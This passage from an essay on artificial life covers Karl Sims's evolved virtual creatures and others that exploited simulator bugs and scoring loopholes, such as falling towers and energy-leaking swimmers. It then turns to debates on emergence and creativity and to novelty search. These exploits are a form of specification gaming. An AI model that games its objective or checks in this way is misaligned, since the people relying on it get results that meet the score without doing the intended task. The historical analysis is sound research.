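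Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersault earns nothing. Suppose the pole is 70 centimetres long and the creature turns upside down with its head on the ground. Krcah's rule gives it a score of about 70 centimetres, the height of its foot. On this reading of Sims's rule it scores zero, because the head is now the lowest part.

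Krcah could not distinguish the somersault from an excellent jump by his numbers alone, and discovered it by watching the creatures. Reading their controllers would have been harder. Sims wrote that it can be difficult to work out how an evolved control system functions, and he considered it a main benefit of artificial evolution that nobody needs to understand it.

### Free energy and self-propulsion

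The falling towers obeyed the simulated laws of physics. Other creatures scored well because the simulation was wrong.

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity and added a resistance like that of water. His first simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. The errors can add energy that a real object would not have. The textbook case is a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, which should keep the same energy forever. If it bounces *f* times a second and each step lasts *h* seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

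1 + (2π*fh*)²

With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight on a spring gains about 0.4 per cent more energy per step if it bounces once a second, and about 39 per cent if it bounces ten times a second. Sims' creatures were more complicated, but they benefited from the same kind of error. The method worked well for ordinary movement, so he had no reason to notice the problem until creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly. The extra energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator in his published papers uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step.

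Some creatures jumped by exploiting a bug in how the program handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare these creatures to impossibly strong grasshoppers. After Sims patched the faults, other creatures evolved that moved without breaking the laws of physics.

In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes another case, in which creatures developed paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. This would not work in reality, because the push of the paddle on the body and the push of the body on the paddle cancel out. Hayles attributes the movement to a bug in how the program defined conservation of momentum.

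The evidence for the paddles is weaker than for the other exploits. Neither of Sims' papers mentions them, and the passage Hayles quotes from him is a general warning about bugs. Hayles had watched his film, and she credits many of the ideas in her essay to conversations with Nicholas Gessler, who had obtained the tape from Sims. The paddles and the grasshoppers might be two descriptions of the same fault, since both involve creatures that strike themselves.

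### The contest for the cube

Sims' second paper replaced the fixed tasks with contests. His reason, which resembles Ray's, was that an organism's fitness in nature depends on the other organisms around it, and these keep changing. The SIGGRAPH paper cites Ray's work on Tierra as evidence that competition can promote complexity, and Ray in turn discussed the block creatures in *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*.

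Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If they finished at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the cube, the first creature's score was

1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

The second creature's score used the same formula with the distances swapped, so the two scores always added up to 2. For example, a creature that ends 1 metre from the cube while its opponent is 3 metres away gets 1.5. If it also pushes the opponent back to 9 metres, it gets 1.8. The formula therefore rewarded getting in the other creature's way as well as reaching the cube. When both creatures were touching the cube, the one that surrounded it more won.

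A tall creature could win by falling onto the cube, which Sims called an "inelegant strategy". To discourage this, he made each creature start behind an imaginary plane on its side of the arena, which sloped up and away from the cube. The creature had to touch both the plane and the ground, so taller creatures started further back. If the plane leans at 45 degrees, a 5-metre tower starts 5 metres behind the foot of the plane and a 10-metre tower starts 10 metres behind it. When either tower falls forward, its top just reaches the foot of the plane, so extra height brings it no closer to the cube. Sims also let the creatures go limp and settle before he placed them, as he had done for walking.

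Most of Sims's evolutions had two populations. Every creature in one population fought the best creature from the other population's previous generation, which took less computation than having everyone fight everyone and was fairer than choosing opponents at random. In some runs the lead switched many times as one population learned to counter the other's latest strategy, while in others one population led throughout.

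Some creatures pushed their opponents away, and others covered the cube to block it off. One nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. Sims collected the best creatures from many runs and played them against each other. The overall winner had two arms, and it batted the cube aside with one and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a creature shaped like a single arm, which used its light sensors to follow the cube.

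### Results and bloopers

Sims discusses the exploits separately from the creatures he accepted. In both papers, he ends his description of the simulator with a warning about bugs. He writes that any that leak energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", as will round-off errors. He adds that this can be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical. He gives the falling bodies a sentence or two among the rules for scoring and starting positions, where he mentions them only as something to prevent, and he includes no pictures of them.

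Sims illustrated the creatures he accepted and introduced them as successful and interesting. He wrote that some of their strategies would be difficult to invent or build by design. Many of the creatures were inelegant. A "surprising number" of the walkers were simple and shuffled or hobbled along at fairly high speeds. Some wagged an appendage in the air and rocked themselves forward. Some creatures evolved to follow a light failed to turn towards it when it was in certain places. The contest paper includes a crab-like creature that walked well but continued blindly past the cube and over its opponent.

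Sims therefore accepted odd or imperfect movement. He was much less tolerant of creatures that got their speed from a fault in the physics or from their starting height. Their scores didn't measure how well a body moved itself through a believable world, so these creatures were not useful to him as a computer graphics researcher.

However, he described both groups in similar language. Sims's web page for his film also has a reel of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", outtakes in which creatures took advantage of the simulator and "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered". In the contest paper, the creatures "discovered" ways of reaching the cube. Some of their counter-strategies took advantage of a specific weakness in the opponent's behaviour, and Sims considered such exchanges among his most interesting results.

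### What the repairs reveal about the designer

Hayles argues that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness function and become explicit when he intervenes. As evidence, she notes that Sims encouraged "interesting" results and prohibited "inelegant" ones, both words from his contest paper. Her main examples are the paddles and the tall creatures that fell onto the cube.

Her argument works well for the tall creatures. A tower that topples onto the cube breaks no physical law and does what the score rewards, so the program was working properly. Sims changed the starting positions because he wanted the creatures to win in some other way, which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

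The paddles support Hayles's argument less well, because Sims had a standard that did not depend on his taste. His program violated conservation of momentum, and a physicist could have identified this fault without knowing what Sims wanted the creatures to do. Hayles might reply that wanting realistic physics, as Sims certainly did, is also an intention. But then every bug fix would reveal an intention in the same sense, and the objection to falling towers would no longer be a special case.

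The word "interesting" comes from a different part of Sims' work. He had tried several ways of pairing up the contestants and had no overall measure of success for comparing them, so he judged the results subjectively. Matching everyone against the previous champion gave the most "interesting" results (the quotation marks are his). He was choosing between experimental set-ups, not responding to a creature that had cheated. A better example for Hayles is a method Sims recommends in the SIGGRAPH paper, in which the user picks the winners that look best from several evolutions and starts new evolutions from those. Sims openly offered this as a way to give the user more influence, so his preferences were explicit even when nothing had gone wrong.

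Hayles also misdescribes one of the repairs. She writes that Sims "put a limit on how tall the creatures can get", but the rule for the contests only moved tall creatures further back. Sims objected to winning by height alone, and tall creatures could still win by other means. He did not even rule out falling. His list of ways to reach the cube includes creatures that reached out while falling forward and landed on top of it, and he makes no complaint about them.

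In her essay, Hayles says that Sims' adjustments "clearly show" that the meaning of the simulation comes from an interaction between the creator, the program, the creatures and the viewer. She repeats most of the passage, including the mistake about height, in the chapter "Simulating Narratives" of *My Mother Was a Computer*. But there she bases the same conclusion on the way people turn such images into stories, which is a safer basis. She reports that viewers of the film cheer the winners, urge on the losers and laugh at the bunglers, even when they know they are watching computer programs. "Cheating" belongs to such a story, since a falling tower has no motive for evading a rule.

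People who rebuilt the system came to share some of Sims' preferences. Miconi and Channon call falling over "trivial, inelegant" behaviour, but they praise their best creatures for "proper exploitation of dynamics". Among these were "bouncers", which shook their joints very quickly and used the momentum to jump forward. Falling and bouncing both exploit physics, but only bouncing met Miconi and Channon's requirement that efficient movement include some repeated motion.

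*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a version of Sims's work that Tim Taylor and Colm Massey ran on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using a commercial physics engine. When they scored swimmers by how far their centre of mass moved, they often got creatures that gave one push and then coasted to a halt. Sims had dealt with this by giving more weight to speed near the end of the trial. Taylor and Massey tried that too, and it helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck with one-push swimmers fairly often. Other creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey also tried other measures, such as the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least.

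Some creatures also moved so violently that the physics engine's calculations broke down and their parts appeared to blow apart. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped any trial that produced too many.

They found that whatever score they used, there often seemed to be a way to do well on it without the behaviour they had hoped for. They thought a careful enough score could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but a detailed list of exclusions would defeat their purpose, which was to give only a general description of a behaviour and have evolution supply the creatures. Simple scores did produce good swimmers in some runs, so they considered the goal at least partially fulfilled.

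Sims also selected by eye, often inspecting a run after a few generations and continuing only if interesting or unusual creatures seemed to be evolving. Even so, he concluded that evolution was "a creative machine" and that a human designer's preconceptions did not limit it.

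## Why was surprise taken as evidence of emergence and creativity?

When Sims called evolution a creative machine, he contradicted an old view of what machines can do. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that holds for computers in general, anything original in a program's output belongs to the programmer.

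Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If it meant that a machine never does anything really new, he doubted that people do either, since their original work may have grown out of what they were taught. He preferred another version, that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

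Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do, or had worked it out in a hurry. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. But he thought that people who denied machines could surprise anyone were assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. That assumption is false, because a programmer can know every rule in a program without foreseeing what the program will do.

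Turing's reply separates giving an order from knowing the result. It doesn't establish that the machine originated anything, since we can also be surprised by the answer to a long sum after guessing carelessly. Artificial life researchers had better examples. Ray and Sims each wrote rules for copying, varying and selecting, and many rounds of these produced a parasite in Ray's system and bodies that could walk in Sims's. Neither man had designed these results himself, so it is harder to give the programmer credit for them.

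Researchers also had a practical reason to look for surprise. In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper argued that researchers would need evolution with continuing emergence to get behaviour "beyond our manual design capability". A researcher who foresees every result has no evidence of having passed that limit. A surprising result suggested a source other than the researcher's plan, but the dispute over what Ray had built into Tierra shows that this inference can be weak.

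### A test with three clauses

By the end of the 1990s, some people in the field thought their colleagues were using the word "emergence" too freely. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, compared two reactions to unexpected program behavior. When a bank's accounting software misbehaves, the programmer expects to work overtime debugging it. When a society of simulated agents does something surprising, researchers may record "emergent behavior" and move on without looking for the cause.

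They had no definition of emergence that everyone would accept, so they borrowed Turing's way round a similar difficulty. He had replaced the question of whether machines think with a test that somebody could carry out. Their test needs a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three clauses:

- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
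- Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes what the running system does as a whole in a language, L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are different, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

A "language" here is mostly a vocabulary. Langton's ant, one of their cases, is a point that moves around a grid of black and white cells, one cell at a time. If the ant lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right; if it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. On an all-white grid, the first four moves paint a two-by-two block black and return the ant to its starting cell. On the fifth move, the ant reaches a cell it has already painted, paints it white again and turns left.

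Langton's ant wanders without any apparent order for about ten thousand moves. It then begins to repeat a cycle of 104 moves that carries it off diagonally for ever, leaving a striped band that researchers call a "highway". The language used to design the ant, L1, contains cells, colours and turns, while the language used to describe its behaviour, L2, contains highways. Nothing in the rules for a single move suggests a highway, and Ronald and colleagues judged that the ant displays emergence.

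Ronald and colleagues gave the opposite verdict on a robot described by the AI researcher Luc Steels. One behaviour made the robot avoid obstacles and another made it seek walls, and with both running it travelled along walls. Steels called this emergent because the robot never senses or uses its distance from the wall as a category, so an observer needs a new term to describe what it does. Ronald and colleagues agreed that the robot's design and its observed behaviour are described in different languages, but they found no surprise. An observer who knows that one behaviour draws the robot towards a wall and the other keeps it from hitting the wall can readily deduce that it will travel along the wall.

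The robot and the ant both satisfy the clauses on design and observation, so only the surprise condition distinguishes them. Ronald and colleagues knew that their test therefore relied heavily on an emotion. Because people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", Ronald and colleagues considered how hard the observer must work to connect L1 with L2, and how soon the surprise fades once the observer tries. Ronald and Sipper (2001) kept the surprise condition when they applied the test to robotics.

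### Surprise that wears off

When Craig Reynolds first reported his flocking boids in 1987, they counted as a clear case of emergence. Twelve years later, Ronald and colleagues thought one could argue that the boids no longer passed their test, because animators used the technique so widely that it surprised nobody. The boids still followed the same rules. If emergence is a property of the flock, it is odd that the flock could lose it because the technique became popular.

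Ronald and colleagues accepted this consequence, writing that the diagnosis depends on the observer's sophistication. They quote Cariani's remark that simulations are "catalysts for emergent processes in our own minds", and other researchers who locate the novelty in the observer. Hayles likewise finds the observer still present in artificial life, as both the teller of its stories and their audience.

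Hindsight makes the trouble worse, because a trick that takes one line to explain afterwards may be very hard to think of beforehand, when the researcher doesn't know which of many possible tricks to look for. Sims had written both the simulator and the score and still hoped for clever limbs, yet his surprise seems naive once someone has explained that a 10-metre tower covers 5 metres by falling over. Ronald and colleagues mention that anyone who defines emergence as a departure from the observer's model can usefully write down their expectations before the run, so that hindsight doesn't change them.

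The roboticist Ronald Arkin offered a less forgiving explanation in 1998, when he asked whether such surprises come from "a shortcoming of the analysis" of a system's building blocks. The emergence test requires observers to know the rules, but not to have thought hard about them. Turing said that most of his own surprises were of this kind.

### Programs that somebody has to run

Defenders of emergence reply that no better analysis is available for some systems. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) says the only way to know what such a system will do is to "press play and find out". The philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition on this idea in the 1990s. He called a feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation.

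The usual example is John Conway's Game of Life, another grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and all other cells die or stay dead. Five live cells in the right arrangement make a "glider", a shape that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. People have used gliders to build patterns that can carry out any computation. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no procedure can determine, for every pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever die out. A cleverer analyst may settle particular cases, but Arkin's negligent observer cannot have overlooked a general method, because none exists.

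This is a good reply for the Game of Life, but it does little to help the case for evolved exploits. If Sims had thought of towers, he could have divided 5 metres by ten seconds and predicted, without a simulation, that a falling one would score well. But he could not easily have calculated whether or when a given run would produce one.

Unpredictability is also easy to produce. A pseudorandom number generator is designed so that nobody can guess its next output, yet no one regards it as an achievement in artificial life. Researchers therefore need another criterion to identify the valuable surprises, and recent authors have suggested different ones.

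*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) tries to describe emergence without relying on human feeling. It considers whether the map from a description of the parts to a description of the whole can be compressed. One short formula gives the centre of mass of a virtual creature, however many blocks it has. A glider has no such formula, since its definition can't be made much shorter than a list of the cell states that count as one. People tend to be surprised by the behaviour of the whole when the map is a long list, but not when it is short. On this account, surprise is a sign that the map can't be compressed much, which two observers could agree on.

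By contrast, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) still defines emergence relative to an observer, but one limited by computing power rather than ignorance. For example, suppose one observer of the Game of Life has much more computing power than another. Both can learn the rule for a single step, which is equally simple for both. To predict many steps ahead, the stronger observer can apply the rule repeatedly. The weaker one doesn't have the computing power to do that, so it has to learn about gliders and other patterns instead. The system displays emergence if the weaker observer finds more structure than the stronger one over many steps, but not over one, and if the difference keeps growing with the size of the problem. On this account, anyone with limited time needs L2, so using it isn't a sign of laziness.

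*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats the fading of surprise similarly. It describes an observer who updates a statistical model on everything the system has produced so far. An output is novel if the model fails to predict it, and the outputs are interesting if the observer can learn from them. Pure noise fails this test because the observer can't learn from it. A flock also fails once the model can predict flocking. An open-ended system would keep surprising an observer who never stopped learning, which is much harder than surprising an audience in Los Alamos once.

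Emergence still has no agreed definition, as Gershenson (2021) admits at the start of *Emergence in artificial life*. *Emergence* (2025) defines it by novelty, then discusses twelve other characteristics that people associate with it, some of which other authors include in their definitions. It suggests that cases of emergence may resemble one another as family members do, without all sharing any one feature.

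### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, thought that the word "emergence" did more harm than good. In his essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence loses any content. Being told that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons gives us no new prediction about either, although it may leave us feeling that we have learned something. He accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if an explanation of how it does so follows.

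Some enthusiasts describe emergence as magical. *Is Emergence Magic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a popular account that uses ant colonies as its example and introduces emergence as "something magical that happens in certain systems".

Eight years before Yudkowsky raised the same worry, Ronald and colleagues warned that calling something emergent should not excuse anyone from explaining it. Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, returned to the test and asked why researchers should care about emergence if their results are publishable and "sometimes profitable". He answered that recognising emergence and studying its causes could improve their methods.

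This is a fair defence of the word as a name for work still to be done, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's point. Ray did that work for the first parasite, 0045aaa, which he traced to one flipped bit in the label of its parent's copy routine. A reader who knows about that bit learns nothing more about the parasite from being told it was emergent. The word is more useful for describing what Ray's rules had left out.

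### Cariani's three kinds of emergence

Peter Cariani addressed this vagueness by defining emergence relative to an observer who has committed to a prediction. As Soler-Adillon explains in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, the observer first models a system by listing its states and how it moves between them, then uses the model to predict what the system will do. If the system comes to behave in a way that the model no longer describes, something has emerged relative to that model.

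Cariani worked out three kinds of emergence with robots in mind, and Ray applied all three to Tierra.

| Kind | What changes in a robot | Ray's example in Tierra |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | how it computes | mutation alters the code that creatures run |
| Semantic | how its symbols relate to the world, through sensing and acting | a label comes to mark a creature's centre instead of its end |
| Pragmatic | the criteria by which it measures performance | exploiting other creatures, and resisting them, begins to affect success |

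Any program that modifies itself can show syntactic emergence. Ray's example of semantic emergence is more curious. The ancestor measures itself by the labels at its beginning and end, but in one run creatures evolved that had no label at the end. They found their beginning and a label in the middle of their code, subtracted one address from the other, and doubled the answer. If such a creature began at address 1,000 and had its second label at 1,040, it would subtract to get 40, then double that to get a size of 80. Ray argued that the label now meant "centre", and his evidence was that the creature doubled the number.

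Ray most valued the pragmatic kind of emergence, and he found it in the parasites and the defences against them. He had to adapt Cariani's scheme to do so, because Cariani placed a robot's semantic functions at the boundary between its computations and the physical world, and Tierra has no contact with the physical world. Ray instead treated each creature's processor as the computing part and the soup of memory as the world, so looking for a label counts as measurement and copying instructions counts as action.

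Cariani had reason to object. The abstract of his thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, criticises purely computational ways of generating new functions, and Tierra is entirely computational. *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) distinguishes new combinations of existing elements from the creation of new elements. Tierra's creatures can only form new combinations of a fixed set of 32 instructions.

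A 1997 paper of his in *Emergence and explanation*, an issue of the journal Intellectica, distinguishes the two by whether an observer must add a new variable to keep predicting the system. An observer who recorded every bit of the soup and every register in Tierra would never need to, but one who recorded only how fast each creature copies itself would need to as soon as parasites appeared, because a host's success would then also depend on what its copy routine did to parasites that used it. Ray's claim is therefore sound for an ecologist's model of Tierra but false for a complete one.

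Boschetti and Gray, in *A Turing test for emergence*, apply the objection to computer models in general. They argue that a program without outside input while it runs only transforms the information in its code and starting data, just as Pythagoras' theorem contains only what was already implicit in Euclid's axioms and the rules of inference. This is close to Lovelace's view, but it draws on modern logic. They concede that a model helps our finite minds see consequences of our own code that we sometimes cannot envisage, which is all Turing had asked for.

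### Is a somersault creative?

Theories of creativity require the result to be good, which none of these accounts of emergence do. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990 and later editions), calls ideas or artefacts creative if they are new, surprising and valuable. Lehman and colleagues use the standard definition, which requires only originality and effectiveness, not surprise. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger discuss it in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). Peter Krcah's somersaulting creature, which swung its foot up over its head to earn a high score for jumping, is a good test case for all these criteria.

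Krcah's creature meets the emergence test's design condition, since Krcah specified its blocks, joints, artificial neurons and simulated physics. It also meets the observation condition, because "jump" and "somersault" are not terms used in that design. Krcah was certainly surprised, but how long the surprise should last depends on what needs explaining. The score is easy to explain once we know that the foot started lowest. It is much harder to work out how the creature's neurons and joints produce the kick at the right moment, so the kick may still count as emergent.

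Boden distinguishes what is new to the mind that produced it from what is new in all of history. The somersault was new to this population and to Krcah's experiment, though acrobats had turned somersaults long before. She also distinguishes exploring a space of possibilities from transforming the space so that new things become possible. Krcah's creature is a case of exploration, because his rules for building bodies had allowed a long pole with a heavy head from the start.

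The somersaulter is thus new and surprising. Comparing it with an imaginary creature that lifts its whole body 70 centimetres off the ground and gets the same score shows how far the remaining criteria help.

| Criterion | Somersaulter | Real jumper |
|---|---|---|
| Design and behaviour call for different vocabularies | yes | yes |
| Surprises the designer | yes | yes |
| New to the experiment | yes | yes |
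| Effective by the written score | yes | yes |
| Valuable to somebody who wants jumping | no | yes |

Only the last row separates the exploit from the wanted result, and the emergence test has no equivalent criterion. Ronald and colleagues say their surprise clause embodies the deliberation and emotion in human value judgements, but the observer never has to say whether the surprise was welcome. In their opening comparison, the bank's programmer and the artificial life researcher may see equally surprising behaviour, but they react differently because the bank had a use for the program. Sipper lists "bloat" among the emergent phenomena he has seen in evolved programs, although people who evolve programs generally try to get rid of it. Bloat is the build-up of code that makes programs longer without making them better.

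Writing down expectations beforehand would not show which results researchers wanted. Sims came to expect that his creatures would find any bug that leaked energy, so the next such creature might not have surprised him, though he still didn't want it. Ray wanted an ecology in Tierra but hardly dared to expect one. A record of forecasts would count Ray's parasites as emergent and might leave out the later cheats in Sims' simulator, without anyone judging which of them was useful.

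Cariani's scheme does separate the somersaulter from the parasites, but on different grounds. Krcah's criterion stayed fixed and the somersaulter scored extremely well on it, so there was no pragmatic emergence. In Tierra, where the parasites evolved, what counted as success changed during the run. Cariani's warning about usefulness concerned machines that form their own criteria, but Krcah's creature had only the criterion he gave it and was still useless to anyone who wanted jumping.

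The creativity criteria allow for the designer's wishes, under "valuable" or "effective", but they don't specify whose wishes count. Judged by the written score, every successful exploit is effective by definition, but judged by what Krcah wanted, the somersault fails. Sport has the same difficulty. In 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, a technique that can carry an athlete's body over while the centre of mass passes underneath. Someone who thought the event should measure how high people can raise their weight might have called this a loophole, but the officials judged the jump by whether the bar stayed up.

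Runco and Jaeger trace the standard definition to the psychologist Morris Stein, who in 1953 specified who judges a work. For Stein, a creative work is a novel one "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time. The group's members need not want the creature to jump. Lehman and colleagues included the somersaulter in their collection as an example of evolution's creativity, and researchers who enjoy such stories may find it satisfying. Under Stein's definition, their approval could make the somersault creative years after the experiment.

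## Why did some researchers give up objectives altogether?

A researcher who writes an explicit fitness function decides in advance which results to approve of. Thomas Ray thought this took away much of evolution's creativity. In *Evolution as Artist* (Ray, 1997), he compared evolution with painters and sculptors, and wrote that until recently people had known its work in only one medium, carbon chemistry. He thought the cheetah and the hummingbird surpassed anything by the best human artists.

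One of Ray's examples of a looser arrangement was Karl Sims' contest for the cube. *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, a section of Ray's essay, describes the contest as a loosening of the fitness function, because much of a creature's fitness depended on its evolving opponent rather than on anything Sims had specified. Ray ended the 1996 version of the passage by saying that the contests contain a significant component of natural selection. In 1997 he added that this "allows greater creativity on the part of evolution".

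Neither version gives evidence for the added claim. Ray doesn't compare the contestants with the swimmers and walkers. Sims had bred those for fixed tasks, yet Ray called them a "bewildering and fascinating array" and credited their variety to the flexible way Sims encoded bodies. The goal of the contests wasn't very loose either, since the formula for winning never changed.

Ray argued that to get the most from evolution, people should set up an environment, supply raw materials and then only watch. He accepted that someone who gives no guidance "can not necessarily expect evolution to produce a useful product". He hoped instead for something like the Cambrian explosion, or the origin of sex or of multicellular organisms. Without the right conditions, he expected digital evolution to produce only variations on existing themes, and he admitted that nobody knew whether it could ever match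 life on Earth.

### Counting what survives

Researchers who take life on Earth as the standard need a way to compare computer runs with it. The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard had been working on one since the early 1990s. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) attached a counter to every component of an evolving system, such as a genotype in a program or a family of species in the fossil record. The counter goes up by one for each unit of time the component exists, on the reasoning that useful innovations tend to last.

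Suppose three genotypes are alive at step 10. One has existed since step 1, another since step 7, and the third has just appeared, so their counters are 10, 4 and 1. The diversity is 3, the total activity is 15, and the mean activity is 5.

Genotypes can also last through luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Whenever a creature in the simulation reproduced or died, a randomly chosen shadow creature did the same. The shadow had the same births, deaths and mutation rate, but its genotypes survived only by luck. If the shadow's mean activity in the example is 4, only 1 of the 5 points is a sign of adaptation.

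The shadow also showed how old a genotype must be before its survival looks better than chance, which in one run was about 210,000 time steps. "New activity" measures how many genotypes are reaching roughly that age, and so how fast proven innovations are appearing.

Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term evolution into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
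|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | none | none | every neutral shadow, and some runs of Echo |
| 2 | bounded | positive | bounded | the other runs of Echo |
| 3 | keeps growing | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

In John Holland's model Echo, agents gather resources and fight, trade or mate depending on whether the strings of letters they carry match. With mutation rates near zero or near one, Echo did no better than its shadow. At intermediate rates, with frequent interactions and a fairly high tax on resources, adaptations kept arriving, but diversity never grew without limit. Diversity did keep growing in two fossil databases, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals.

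This comparison favours the fossils in some ways. Bedau and colleagues built no shadow model for them, because they took a family's presence in the record as good evidence that it was well adapted. They also acknowledged that palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity seem to rise. Echo received a fixed supply of resources at each step, which probably limited its population from the start, and therefore the number of genotypes that could be alive at once.

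Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system had reached class 3, and they ranked building one among the field's highest priorities. Their test for class 3 doesn't depend on anyone's surprise, although somebody must still decide what counts as a component. But Lehman and Stanley (2011) note in *Abandoning Objectives* that Alastair Channon's simulated world Geb had passed the test, yet didn't seem to approach the diversity or complexity of nature.

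### The alien that became a car

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida, became interested in open-endedness through Picbreeder, a website he had built with his students. It worked much like Richard Dawkins' *Blind Watchmaker* program. The site showed a user fifteen images, the user clicked on an appealing one, and fifteen mutated versions of it appeared. A small network of mathematical functions produced each image by calculating every pixel's brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users could publish their images for others to continue breeding.

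In 2007 Stanley found a picture resembling an alien's face and began breeding from it to get more alien faces. He recounts in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the eyes moved down the image and turned into wheels, and he ended up with a car. If he had been looking for a car, he would never have chosen the alien, since the two look nothing alike. He had the alien to start from only because another user had made it. When he traced the ancestry of other striking images, such as a teapot, a butterfly and a skull, he found that their ancestors almost never resembled them.

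Kenneth Stanley says in Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* that his experience with Picbreeder "had a huge impact on my whole life." The US National Science Foundation had earlier refused to fund Picbreeder because its objective wasn't clear.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested the idea by turning images from Picbreeder into targets. They used the same software, but replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target. One target was the skull, which users had reached in 74 generations through images like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The automated search failed to reproduce the more complex images. It reproduced simpler ones, but with much larger networks than the originals. Woolley and Stanley point out that the software's limits can't explain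 the failures, because it had already produced all these images.

The experiment is good evidence that selecting pictures for their resemblance to a skull is a bad way to breed one. It is weaker evidence for searching without a target, because the two searches had different tasks. The automated search had to produce a particular skull, while Picbreeder's users would have been equally happy with a picture of something else. If the users started again from scratch, they would probably find other good pictures and no skull. They also knew what faces and cars look like and could recognise the beginnings of them, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison cannot do.

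### Rewarding whatever is new

Picbreeder needed people to click on images. To automate the search, Stanley and his student Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of evolved surprises, replaced people's interest with novelty. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced the method at an artificial life conference and linked open-ended evolution to hard problems in machine learning.

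Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The researcher first chooses how to describe a behaviour in numbers, for example by the place where a robot ends up. The algorithm then finds the *k* individuals whose behaviour is closest to the new one's, looking both in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. If their distances from the new individual are *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, its novelty is the mean:

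(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

The most novel individuals become parents, and those above a set threshold also join the archive.

Suppose a robot's exit is 10 metres to the north, but a wall blocks the way at 6 metres, and the only route round it begins in the south. Three earlier robots stopped 4, 5 and 6 metres north of the start. With *k* = 2, two new robots get these scores:

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to the two nearest earlier robots | Novelty |
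|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m north | 4 m | 0 m and 1 m | 0.5 |
| B | 3 m south | 13 m | 7 m and 8 m | 7.5 |

A search for the exit breeds from A, which is stuck against the wall. Novelty search breeds from B. If another robot then stops in the same place as B, its nearest neighbours are 0 and 7 metres away and it scores only 3.5. A third robot there scores 0, so later robots have to stop somewhere else to score.

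Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with objective-based search in simulated mazes, using the same algorithm to evolve the robots' neural networks. In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while objective-based search needed 56,334. In a harder maze, where robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search succeeded in three, and choosing parents at random succeeded in four.

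They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot where, as with Sims' towers, falling is an easier way to score than walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling only once, and after a while the only way to do something new is to stay up. Over 50 runs, its robots travelled an average of 4.04 metres in fifteen seconds, while robots bred for distance averaged 2.88 metres. Its best robot went 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best robot bred for distance.

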